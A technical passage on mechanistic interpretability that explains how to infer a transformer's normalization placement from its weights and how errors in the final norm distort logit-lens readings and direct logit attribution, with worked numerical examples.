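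A hypothetical checkpoint has d = 4096, 40 blocks and a vocabulary of 100,000. Its tensors have numbers instead of names, but the tokenizer is available. Each block contains four attention matrices, three MLP matrices, two vectors of length 4096 and two of length 128. One more vector of length 4096 follows the last block. The checkpoint has no biases.

The file has 40 × 2 + 1 = 81 vectors of length 4096 and 80 of length 128. This rules out an ordinary sandwich norm, which would have four gain vectors of length 4096 per block. The remaining candidates are pre-norm, output-norm, a parallel block with two pre-norms and, less plausibly, post-norm with an extra norm at the end. The short vectors are almost certainly query and key gains, so the head width is 128. The query matrix has 4096 outputs and the key matrix 1024, so there are 32 query heads and 8 key heads.

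Qwen3 has this inventory and is pre-norm, but an output-norm model could have it too. LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) describes models that apply RMSNorm to the queries and keys and again to attention's output, instead of using pre-norm. Hugging Face's *EXAONE 4* page confirms that the MLP's output also has a norm. If the query and key gains are one head wide, the small tensors look exactly like Qwen3's. This checkpoint is neither of the two published EXAONE 4.0 models, which have widths of 5120 and 2048, but another developer could have used the same design.

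EXAONE 4.0 also has a feature that can't be identified from any small tensor. In the 32-billion-parameter version, three of every four layers use RoPE and attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, while the fourth attends to the whole text without RoPE. A candidate with the right norms would still be wrong if it applied RoPE in every layer. Testing with passages shorter than 4,096 tokens makes the window irrelevant, but RoPE still has to be applied in the right layers.

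If the stored gains vary but are nearly all positive and around 1, ordinary storage is much more likely than zero-centred storage, and folding is ruled out. If the gains also rise with depth, that fits both pre-norm and output-norm. Pre-norm is favoured if one series of gains matches the column lengths of the query, key and value matrices and the other matches those of the MLP's reading matrices. These matches also show which gain belongs to which sublayer.

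**Residual stream.** This test has to wait, because the investigator has no trusted program.

The column means of the matrices that write to the residual stream are about as large as in random weights, which fits both LayerNorm, which mean-centers, and RMSNorm, which doesn't. The missing biases favour RMSNorm only weakly.

**Loss.** The investigator runs the four placements with RMSNorm, query-key normalization before RoPE and an ε of 10⁻⁶. If the column lengths didn't show which long gain belongs to attention, each placement needs two runs, one for each assignment. The checkpoint almost certainly uses pre-norm if sequential pre-norm gives an ordinary loss that falls with more context, the parallel version is clearly worse, and output-norm and post-norm stay near 11.5.

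If the best candidate had a loss of 5, all four could still share an error. Comparing its loss with that of a published model of similar size would help, but losses per token aren't comparable between tokenizers. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text makes them comparable.

To test the finer choices, the investigator makes four changes to the best candidate, one at a time: swapping the query and key gains, moving query and key normalization after RoPE, replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm, and setting ε to 10⁻⁵. Long passages are best for testing the change to ε. Suppose the first two changes clearly raise the loss and the other two change it by less than two standard errors.

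The result is a sequential pre-norm model with per-head query-key normalization and ordinary gain storage. RMSNorm is likely, mainly because most recent models without norm biases use it. The loss doesn't show whether ε is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, whether the builders trained with LayerNorm and then converted the weights, or whether a later fine-tuning run changed the design. An analysis that depends on the stream's mean should be run with both the RMSNorm and LayerNorm formulas.

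### Which test to use

The table ranks the tests from strongest to weakest for the question each one addresses. "Trusted program" means the original code or a port that reproduces it, in either case with access to intermediate vectors.

| Test | Access needed | What it can settle | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing recorded logits | weights, and outputs with their input tokens | the whole design, apart from equivalent versions | very strong, even for quiet errors |
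| Unit-RMS and doubling tests | trusted program | placement and query-key normalization | exact apart from ε and rounding |
| Adding a constant to a norm's input | trusted program | LayerNorm or RMSNorm, for that norm | exact apart from rounding |
| Singular-value test | complete logit vectors for more than d prompts | formula of the final norm only | strong in 32-bit precision |
| Loss comparison | weights and tokenizer | placement, gain storage, usually query-key normalization | strong for loud errors, weak for quiet ones |
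| Match with a published parent model | weights | most of the design | strong if the match is clear |
| Inventory of small tensors | file header | number of norms; learned query and key gains | strong for excluding designs; can't separate pre-norm from output-norm |
| Tensor names | file header | placement | moderate; converters reuse names |
| Gain values | small tensors | storage convention and folding | moderate; weak for placement |
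| Growth of the stream | trusted program | post-norm or not | moderate; weak among the other placements |
| Column means | writing matrices | whether someone centred the weights | weak for the original formula |

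## How a wrong guess distorts the logit lens

The logit lens reads token predictions from the residual stream partway through a model, as if the model stopped there. Every reading passes through the final norm, so a mistake in that norm affects the results at every depth. If the mistake is only in the lens code, the model still runs correctly, so checking its loss won't reveal the mistake.

### What the lens computes

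Let h be one token's stream after some block, N the final norm with its gain and any bias, and W_U the unembedding matrix. The lens computes

logits = W_U N(h)

and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula from the pre-norm update. Every later sublayer adds its output to the stream, so the model's actual logits are

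logits = W_U N(h + all later outputs)

In a pre-norm model, the logit lens at a given layer returns exactly what the model would output if every later sublayer's output were zero.

This result describes a modified model, and the real model may never use what the lens finds. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies transformers that run the same blocks repeatedly, points out that a value can be easy to decode from the residual stream without affecting later computation.

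The safest way to write a lens is to copy the last steps of the model's code. *Beyond the Training Horizon* does this by using each checkpoint's final norm and output matrix. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) does it for Huginn, a model that repeats a group of blocks and then finishes with two more, called the coda. One of the paper's two lenses applies RMSNorm and the unembedding matrix. The other first sends the residual stream through the coda, normalizing before and after it as Huginn does.

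### Leaving out the final norm

Published formulas sometimes omit N. *LLM Microscope* (2025), for example, defines the lens logits as W_U h. Applying that formula literally to a pre-norm stream gives the wrong confidence and often the wrong ranking.

If the final norm is an RMSNorm with equal gains, omitting it makes only the confidence wrong, because all logits are multiplied by the same number. That number depends on the length of the residual vector, which usually grows with depth. Suppose the vector keeps the same direction while its RMS rises from 2 to 16, about as much as in GPT-2 small. If the gains are 1 and the correct logits are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the top token's probability is 37% throughout when the norm is applied. Without the norm, it rises from 40% to 80%. In a plot of these values, the model would appear to settle gradually on an answer, although only the vector's length has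 changed.

In real models the norm's gains are uneven, so leaving the final norm out of the lens also changes which tokens rank highest. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, used the lens on GPT-2 medium to find which tokens lose the most probability when the stream passes through the norm before attention. In the last block, the list included "the", "a", "English" and "Russian". When they left the final norm out of the lens, the list included "externalToEVAOnly" and "quickShipAvailable", which had nothing to do with the text.

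### Leaving out or misreading the gain

A lens can also divide by the RMS correctly but use the wrong gain. Consider a model with d = 4, a final RMSNorm with a gain of (2, 1, 1, 0.5), and a vocabulary of three tokens with these rows in the unembedding matrix:

- "Rome": (1, 0, 0, 0)
- "Paris": (0, 0, 2, 2)
- "the": (0, 1, 1, 0)

The stream from earlier examples, (9, 1, 3, 3), becomes (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) after division by its RMS and (3.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3) after the gain. The logit is 3.6 for "Rome" and 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.8 for "Paris". The table compares this reading with four faulty ones.

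| Lens | "Rome" | "Paris" | "the" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | "Rome", 82% |
| No gain | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | "Paris", 57% |
| No norm at all | 9 | 12 | 4 | "Paris", 95% |
| Zero-centred gain used as stored | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0 | "Rome", 80% |
| Norm applied twice | 3.93 | 0.82 | 0.44 | "Rome", 93% |

Leaving out the gain changes the top token because "Rome" depends on a coordinate that the gain doubles, while half the evidence for "Paris" comes from a coordinate that the gain halves. Leaving out the whole norm produces the same wrong token with a much higher probability.

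The fourth row covers the case where the file stores zero-centred gains, here (1, 0, 0, −0.5), and the lens uses them without adding 1. Each resulting logit equals the correct logit minus the logit from the lens without a gain. For "Paris", this gives 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6. In this example the top token is still correct and its probability is almost right, but "Paris" and "the" have swapped ranks, which you would miss if you checked only the top token.

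Using the stored values directly can even reverse the token ranking. If every stored value were −0.2, the applied gain would be 0.8, so this mistake would multiply the correct logits by −0.25 and the lens would rank the least likely token first. The opposite mistake, adding 1 to gains that a converter has already adjusted, adds the logits computed without a gain to the correct ones. In the example this gives 5.4, 4.2 and 1.6, so "Rome" still ranks first but its probability falls to 76%.

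If someone has folded the final gain into the unembedding matrix, the lens should still divide by the RMS but use a gain of 1. Combining the original gain with the folded matrix would apply the gain twice.

### Using RMSNorm for LayerNorm

As the comparison of the two formulas showed, using RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm multiplies the normalized vector by sin θ and adds cos θ to every coordinate, where θ is the angle between the stream and the uniform vector. In the logits, the added constant becomes

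cos θ · W_U γ

where γ is the final gain. W_U γ has one entry per vocabulary token and doesn't depend on the text. The wrong formula therefore favours the same tokens in every reading, or disfavours them if cos θ is negative.

Suppose the three-token model uses LayerNorm with the same gain and no bias. The correct logits are then 3.33, −1 and −1.33, and "Rome" has a probability of 98%. W_U γ is (2, 3, 2) and cos θ is 0.8, so applying RMSNorm instead multiplies the correct logits by 0.6 and then adds 1.6, 2.4 and 1.6. The addition raises "Paris" by 0.8 relative to the other two tokens, and the probability of "Rome" falls to 82%.

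In GPT-2 XL, cos θ is about −0.2 at the average angle. If one token's entry in W_U γ is 5 higher than another's, the wrong formula lowers its logit by 1 relative to the other, which reduces its relative probability by a factor of about 2.7. The error can also change with depth, because θ can, and this may look like a gradual change in the model's prediction. In models whose stream is almost perpendicular to the uniform vector, the error is usually small.

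LayerNorm's bias β has a similar but legitimate effect, adding W_U β to every reading. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) isolated this contribution in GPT-2 medium by putting a zero vector, which LayerNorm turns into β, through the lens. The top tokens were a comma, "the" and "and". A lens that omits β makes such tokens look less likely than they should.

Katz and colleagues got the same three tokens from gradient vectors with a length of about 0.001. In a model with d = 1024, such a vector has an RMS of about 0.00003, so the constant ε, if set to 10⁻⁵, keeps the normalized RMS near 0.01 instead of 1. The bias then determines almost all of the lens's output. Katz and colleagues suggest normalizing very short vectors before applying the lens. Ordinary residual stream vectors are usually much longer, so ε affects them less.

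### Normalizing a state twice

Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library returns the last hidden state after the final norm, according to *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026). In a pre-norm model, the other hidden states are unnormalized residual streams. A loop that applies the final norm to every hidden state is therefore correct at every depth except the last, where it normalizes twice.

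With RMSNorm and equal gains, the second pass does nothing, because it divides out the common factor the first pass applied. With uneven gains, the second pass applies them again. In the three-token example, the first pass gives (3.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3), which has an RMS of 1.83. The second pass turns this into (3.93, 0.11, 0.33, 0.08) and raises the probability of "Rome" from 82% to 93%. In a real model, the error could look like a sudden rise in confidence in the last block.

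In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of how Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 models count letters, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) avoid this by normalizing a state only if it isn't already the output of a norm. They refer to the model's "corresponding" norm, which could be read as the norm in the nearest block. A standard lens needs the final norm, because each block's norms have their own gains.

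An experiment by Katz and Belinkov illustrates how an extra norm can change the tokens that the lens shows. They averaged the residual streams at layer 15 of GPT-2 medium over 100 factual prompts and read the result with the correct lens, before and after the block's first norm. The extra norm replaced four of the top ten tokens, removing "The", "not", "a" and "India" and adding "subsidiaries", "combining", "downtown" and "Redmond". Katz and Belinkov interpret this change as a useful filter that the model applies before attention, but it is a distortion for someone who only wants to read the stream.

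### Why post-norm models need a different lens

A post-norm model normalizes the stream after every addition, so even with later sublayers set to zero, the stream still changes as it passes through the later norms, each with its own gain. The standard lens skips these norms. If one coordinate has a gain of 1.1 in each of 20 later norms and another has a gain of 1, the model would enlarge the first about 6.7-fold relative to the second, and the standard lens would leave this out.

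Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, developed a repair for Leela Chess Zero, a chess network with 15 post-norm layers of width 768. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and an output head turns their final vectors into probabilities for the legal moves. Before each addition, the network also multiplies the old stream by a constant α of about 2.34, a method called DeepNorm that stabilizes training. To read layer k, they do the following:

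1. Set the outputs of all attention and MLP sublayers after layer k to zero.
2. Keep every later LayerNorm and its gain, but set its bias to zero.
3. Recompute the mean and standard deviation in each of these norms from the shortened stream.
4. Pass the result to the output head.

Sandmann and colleagues justify these choices by writing the network's final vector as a sum, with one term for the input, one for each sublayer's output, one for the biases and one for the means that the norms subtract. Every later norm multiplies the earlier terms by its gain and divides them by the standard deviation of its input. Reading layer k means dropping the later layers' contributions, but the remaining terms still need the later gains to match the form of the output head's usual input. The norm biases enter the sum like the attention and MLP biases, so the later ones are dropped too. The factor α has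 no effect once the later sublayers' outputs are removed, because each LayerNorm divides it out.

Dropping the norm biases is the most debatable choice. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that these biases might help convert one layer's representation into the next, so removing them could worsen the reading. But keeping them changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

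To test the repaired lens, they let the move predictions from different depths play against each other. Playing strength rose at every step:

| Layer, counting from 0 | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

Games on the chess site Lichess showed the same trend, though less smoothly. The repaired lens extracts usable information about moves, because random distortion wouldn't produce steadily better chess.

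A second result supports the readings more directly. In some puzzles, the lens showed the winning move at an intermediate layer, but the full network played a different move. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice. The network then solved 62.4% of those puzzles, but only 34.4% of the puzzles where the lens hadn't shown the winning move at any layer. The right move was therefore easier to recover in positions where the lens had shown it.

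The same reasoning should apply to other models that normalize the stream itself. Double-norm models need the repair too. A mix-norm model needs it only for layers in its post-norm part, and the result then goes through the usual final norm. BERT's readout includes the extra matrix, activation function and LayerNorm in its prediction head, so these have to stay.

The opposite mistake, using the repaired lens on a pre-norm model, passes the stream through dozens of gains that the model never applies to it. This is likely to distort the lens's output more than leaving out one gain would.

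### What sandwich norm changes

A lens on the residual stream works the same way for pre-norm, sandwich norm and output-norm, because all three change the stream only by adding to it. If the later additions are set to zero, the stream reaches the final norm unchanged, so the formula is still W_U N(h). *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the final norm in this way to intermediate states of OLMo 3, an output-norm model, after mapping them to the last layer's coordinates.

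The vector to set to zero is the one the model adds to the stream, after any output norm. If the output norm is a LayerNorm with a bias and only the sublayer's raw output is set to zero, the model still adds the bias to the stream. An RMSNorm without a bias maps zero to zero, so zeroing either vector gives the same result.

If a trusted program supplies the stream, an investigator can use the logit lens without knowing whether the model uses pre-norm, output-norm or sandwich norm. The investigator mainly needs to know whether the model normalizes the stream between blocks and exactly what the final norm does. Sandwich norm does affect how to read a single sublayer's contribution, which has to include the output norm. Placement also matters when the investigator runs the model, because the wrong placement produces the wrong stream and the lens can't correct it.

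Gemma 4 multiplies its whole residual stream by a stored number after each block. The lens can skip the factors applied after the layer being read if they are positive, because the final norm removes any common scale. In models with several residual streams, the lens first has to combine the streams as the model does at the end.

### The lens's own bias

The logit lens can be unreliable even with the right norm, so strange readings don't prove that the norm is wrong. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that the lens gives each vocabulary token with the average in the model's output. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

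"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" gives two main reasons why the logit lens can be unreliable. The lens sets the outputs of later sublayers to zero, which removes a constant that the model relies on if those outputs aren't zero on average. The representation also drifts with depth, partly because a few very large coordinates appear in some layers and not in others.

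Their tuned lens corrects for both. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a vector b and computes

logits = W_U N(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b so that the result matches the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all the models tested.

This flexibility can also hide a wrong norm. If N is an RMSNorm but the model uses LayerNorm, a matrix A that subtracts the mean makes the normalized vector exactly right. The matrix A can also make up for much of a missing gain. A good fit from a tuned lens therefore isn't evidence that the investigator has identified the final norm.

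Later studies disagree about how much the choice of lens matters. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. The logit lens, by contrast, shows rare tokens in the early layers, so seeing them there is weak evidence of a wrong norm. The two lenses can also lead to different conclusions about what the first layers do.

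Other comparisons found smaller differences. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens had no clear effect on the results, though this was an exploratory test with one random seed. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried a restricted tuned lens that can't rotate the residual stream's coordinates. With this lens, the expected answers appeared among the top ten tokens slightly less often in four of six models.

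A tuned lens sometimes does worse, possibly because it is trained to match the model's final answer. It can therefore show that answer early instead of the steps leading to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. Sandmann and colleagues avoided trained lenses for this reason, since they were looking for layers that disagree with the output.

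A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the last layer on average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) writes it as W_U N(Jh), where J is the matrix of these average effects. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. All these versions contain the final norm N, so switching lenses doesn't remove the need to identify it.

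### Checks that expose a wrong norm

After the last block, the logit lens has no later outputs to leave out, so it should reproduce the model's own logits, apart from rounding. The lens's natural bias disappears at this point, but the effects of most mistakes in the final norm remain. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* checks for agreement at the last layer in every run. The comparison should cover all logits, not only the top token, because two of the four faulty readings in the table above keep the right top token.

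The investigator has to take the last stream before the final norm, directly from the last block's output. If the software returns a state that is already normalized, a lens without any norm reproduces the logits exactly at the last layer but is wrong at every other layer. A correct lens would normalize that state twice and fail to reproduce the logits. The earlier RMS test, applied with the final norm's gain and bias, shows whether the state is already normalized.

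The last-layer check can miss a few other mistakes. If the stream's mean is close to zero after the last block but larger after earlier ones, the check would not reveal a mix-up between LayerNorm and RMSNorm. In a post-norm model, the check can't distinguish the standard lens from the repaired one, because no norms remain after the last layer and the two lenses agree there. The following checks work at any depth.

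| Check | Correct result | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stream by 10 before applying the lens | same logits, apart from the effect of ε | missing final norm |
| Add 10 to every entry of the stream | same logits under LayerNorm, usually different ones under RMSNorm | wrong formula |
| Put a zero vector through the lens | equal logits if neither the norm nor the unembedding has a bias | unwanted bias |
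| Run the model with all later additions set to zero | same logits as the lens | wrong gain, wrong formula or skipped post-norm layers |

The last check is the most thorough because it tests the definition of the lens directly. A post-norm program will add the biases of the later norms unless the investigator sets them to zero, so both sides of the comparison have to include them or both leave them out. Testing one middle layer on a few passages should be enough to expose a systematic mistake.

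Any comparison with the model's output depends on the program that produces that output. If the investigator wrote both the program and the lens from the same wrong guess about the final norm, their outputs will agree perfectly. Comparing them with logits recorded from the original model would reveal the error.

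## How a wrong guess distorts direct attribution

The logit lens converts the whole residual stream into logits. Direct logit attribution splits the final stream into the vectors that the embeddings, attention heads and MLPs added to it, and calculates how much each vector raised or lowered a token's logit. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens to single components. Direct logit attribution depends more on norm placement than the lens does, because any norm between a component and the logits can rescale that component's contribution.

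### Splitting a logit in a pre-norm model

In a pre-norm model, the stream r after the last block is a plain sum:

r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

One of these vectors is the token's embedding. The others are the outputs of the heads and MLPs, plus any biases of the writing matrices. If w is a token's row in the unembedding matrix and the final norm is a LayerNorm, the token's logit is

logit = w · (γ ⊙ (r − μ**1**)) / σ + w · β

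Subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gain and taking the dot product with w are all linear, so the investigator can do them for each vector separately and add up the results. The division is different, because σ depends on all the vectors together. Direct logit attribution gets around this by using the σ that the model computed for this token and dividing every part by it:

contribution of cᵢ = w · (γ ⊙ (cᵢ − μᵢ**1**)) / σ

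Here μᵢ is the mean of cᵢ. These means sum to μ, so the contributions plus the bias term w · β equal the logit exactly. If the unembedding has a bias, it is another constant in the sum. For RMSNorm, the investigator skips the centring and divides by the RMS of r.

Attributing the difference between two logits is often more useful than attributing a single logit, and only requires replacing w with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that anything that raises all logits equally then cancels out.

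In the logit lens example, the stream was (9, 1, 3, 3), the gain was (2, 1, 1, 0.5), and the rows for "Rome" and "Paris" were (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2). The "Rome" row minus the "Paris" row is (1, 0, −2, −2), or (2, 0, −2, −1) after multiplication by the gain. Suppose the stream is the sum of three vectors. The table shows how much each vector adds to the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit, with no bias.

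| Part | Vector | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | LayerNorm, centring forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Attention | (7, −1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| MLP | (1, 0, 2, 1) | −0.6 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Total | (9, 1, 3, 3) | 1.8 | 4.33 | 3 |

Under RMSNorm, the attribution for attention is (14 − 2 − 1)/5 = 2.2. The RMSNorm and LayerNorm totals match the logits from the correct lens for each formula. Forgetting to centre the parts makes the LayerNorm total 3 instead of 4.33.

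Two other mistakes change which component looks important. Leaving out the gain under RMSNorm gives contributions of −0.2, 0.6 and −1, so the MLP appears to matter most and the total has the wrong sign. Normalizing each vector by its own RMS changes the MLP's contribution from −0.6 to −2.45, because it enlarges short vectors more than long ones.

Some papers leave out the final norm. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), for example, derives its attribution formula "ignoring layer normalization". As with the logit lens, omitting the norm changes only the overall scale at a given token if the norm is an RMSNorm with equal gains. Comparisons between tokens or texts are less reliable because that scale can differ between them.

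Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, show how much the scale alone can do. They trained 45 tiny pre-norm models on groups of three symbols, in which a "parent" symbol influences two "child" symbols. Two children that agree are twice as much evidence about the parent as one child, measured in log-odds, which here means the difference between the logits of the parent's two possible values. Apart from the bias term, the log-odds change by the factor

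(numerator₂ / numerator₁) × (σ₁ / σ₂)

where the subscripts stand for one child and two, and the numerator is w · (γ ⊙ (r − μ**1**)). Attention wrote about the same signal after one child as after two that agreed. Most of the increase came from the final LayerNorm, because the stream was shorter after two children.

For example, if the numerator grew by 10% and σ fell from 1 to 0.6, the log-odds would grow by a factor of 1.1/0.6, or 1.83. Direct attribution would then show a component's contribution growing by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, even if the component wrote the same vector both times. Anyone comparing contributions between texts should therefore report the numerator and σ separately.

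### Heads behind an output norm

With output-norm or sandwich norm, the model normalizes a sublayer's raw output before adding it to the stream. Let a be the raw output of attention, which is the sum of the outputs of its heads, and let γ_o be the output gain. If both norms are RMSNorms, the contribution of head h is

w · (γ ⊙ γ_o ⊙ a_h) / (RMS(r) × RMS(a))

The second divisor is the RMS of the combined output a, not of the single head's output a_h. If the output norm is a LayerNorm, the investigator also has to centre a_h and count the norm's bias as a separate part.

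*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives a similar split for Gemma 2, but also separates each head's output by source token, which brings in the input norm. Each term then contains both norms' gains, written as 1 + γ because Gemma stores them zero-centred, and is divided by the RMS of the source token's residual stream and by the RMS of the combined attention output.

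Skipping the output norm can badly distort comparisons between layers. Suppose two sublayers have raw outputs with RMS 8 and 0.5, and their output norms have gains of 1. After normalization, each adds a vector with RMS 1. If both vectors point in the same direction, they contribute equally to any logit, say 0.3 each. Attribution from the raw outputs gives 2.4 and 0.15, a ratio of 16 to 1. The total is also 2.55 instead of 0.6.

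*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured this error in OLMo models, which are output-norm. It compared the sum of the heads' contributions with the value they should add up to, so a correct split gives a ratio of 1. The ratio was 3.05 when the output norm was left out and 0.9999 when it was included. The same check on Llama 3.1, a pre-norm model, gave 1.0008 without any correction. Correcting the attribution didn't change the paper's main causal result, which came from swapping activations between prompts and so didn't require splitting a logit.

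Rankings of heads within one sublayer are more robust. At a given token, all heads of an attention sublayer share the divisor RMS(a), so leaving it out multiplies their contributions by the same number. The ranking stays the same if the output gains are also equal, but uneven gains can change it because they amplify the contributions of heads that write to coordinates with large gains.

Even when the gains are equal, omitting the output norm can change how heads rank after averaging over tokens, because RMS(a) differs between tokens. Suppose RMS(a) is 10 at one token and 1 at another. Head A has a raw contribution of 3 at the first token and 0 at the second, and head B has 0 and 0.9. With the norm applied, A contributes 0.3 summed over both tokens and B contributes 0.9. If the analysis omits the norm, A appears to contribute 3 and B still 0.9, so the ranking reverses.

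The opposite mistake is to apply an output norm that the model doesn't have. This makes every sublayer's output about the same size and hides real differences, such as the growth of MLP outputs with depth in GPT-2 XL.

Whole sublayers are easier to handle than heads. If the investigator copies the vector that the model adds to the stream, the pre-norm formula applies unchanged to output-norm and sandwich norm. Gemma 4 needs a further correction because it multiplies the stream by a stored number after each block. A contribution from block 10 therefore has to be multiplied by the numbers for block 10 and every later block. Early and late contributions get different factors, so the factors don't cancel as they do in the logit lens.

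### Post-norm and the product of later norms

In a post-norm model, every norm after a component rescales what the component wrote. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, worked out the exact split for this placement. If F_k is the output of sublayer k, s_k is the standard deviation that the norm after it divides by, and K is the number of sublayers, the part of the final vector that comes from F_k is

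(γ_k ⊙ γ_{k+1} ⊙ … ⊙ γ_K) ⊙ F_k / (s_k × s_{k+1} × … × s_K)

The token's input embedding goes through all K norms, while each norm's bias goes through only the norms after it. Mickus and colleagues put all the biases, along with the means that the norms subtract, into one separate term. Their terms reproduced BERT's final vectors to within about 10⁻⁷.

The divisors make early contributions much smaller. Suppose the gains are 1, the stream has an RMS of 1, and each sublayer adds an orthogonal vector half that size. The norm then divides the sum by its RMS, which is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.118. After 24 sublayers, as many as BERT-base has, the first sublayer's contribution has shrunk by a factor of 1.118²⁴, or about 14.5, and the last sublayer's by a factor of only 1.118. The pre-norm formula would treat the two contributions as equal because they were equally large when the model added them, but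 the last one is 13 times larger in the final vector.

BERT shows the same tendency. Mickus and colleagues measured each term's share of the final vector, with the shares summing to 1. The input embedding dominated in the early layers, but its share fell to 0.045 by the last. In the simplified example it would be about 0.005, so BERT preserves its input better than unrelated updates of the size used there would.

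The MLPs had a share of at least 0.4 in most layers, while attention never averaged more than 0.3. Mickus and colleagues suggest this is partly because each block's MLP comes after its attention, so the MLP's output passes through one fewer norm.

The separate term for biases and means made up as much as 23% of BERT's output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* drops the attention and MLP biases from its attribution because they are the same for every input. But later norms divide these biases by scales that differ from token to token, so their contributions to the logits vary. In a post-norm model, this also applies to every norm bias except the last. The paper limits its method to pre-norm models and says that post-norm models such as BERT need a different decomposition.

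For BERT, the split is exact only through the last block. The prediction head contains an activation function, so contributions to the final vector don't translate into logit contributions that add up exactly.

Leela Chess Zero multiplies the old stream by about 2.34 before adding each new contribution. This factor cancels out in the logit lens but changes attribution considerably, because it enlarges the earlier contributions and not the new one. Suppose the gains are 1 and each of Leela's 30 sublayers writes an unrelated vector half the size of the stream before multiplication. The first contribution then shrinks about 4.6-fold by the end, compared with 28-fold without the multiplier.

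The product formula also applies to double-norm models and to the post-norm part of mix-norm models.

### Is a fixed scale accurate?

Direct attribution holds the scale σ fixed. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the observed logit, but they only approximate the effect of removing a component, because removing it would also change σ.

Baroni and colleagues measured the difference in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. To find each attention head's direct effect, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, recomputed the final LayerNorm and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They then compared this effect with the attribution that uses the original scale. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%). It was 58% in a version that had received ordinary fine-tuning, and zero in the version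 without LayerNorm.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula that helps explain such large gaps. Let D be a component's contribution at the original scale, S the original scale, and S′ the scale after its removal. If no later component reacts and the bias terms are left aside, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × D

Suppose the logit is 15, D is 0.5, and removing the component shortens the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the size of the change D alone would suggest. The 0.30 term depends on the whole logit and not on D, so the relative error can be largest for heads that hardly affect the token. Many heads have little direct effect on any given token, which could account for much of the 49%.

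Rushing and Nanda found that removing a head usually shortens the stream. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. S/S′ was above 1 on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across several models, the change of scale offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, though they treat this as a rough guide. They recommend either freezing the norm's scale during the experiment or not replacing outputs with zeros.

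Some components affect the output almost entirely through the normalization scale. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which write large vectors that affect all logits about equally. They therefore contribute almost nothing to the difference between two logits, but they make the model less confident by lengthening the residual stream. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the version without LayerNorm.

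In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) takes the removal of LayerNorm as evidence that treating the norm as linear, with a fixed scale, probably doesn't hide important behaviour. After fine-tuning on about 500 million tokens, GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its norms. The scale also varies little between texts, except at the first token and end-of-text markers.

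That conclusion applies more clearly to the fine-tuned model than to the original. When Heimersheim froze all the scales of the original model at once, the loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined, whereas random guessing gives 10.8. Freezing is also cruder than attribution, because it gives all ordinary tokens the same average scale, while attribution uses each token's own scale. Neither result measures attribution's accuracy, so Baroni and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of it.

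An investigator could run the attribution on a version of the model without LayerNorm, where the attribution equals the direct effect. But the results would then describe a different model. Baroni and colleagues say that this model's internals are similar but not identical to the original's, and they advise caution.

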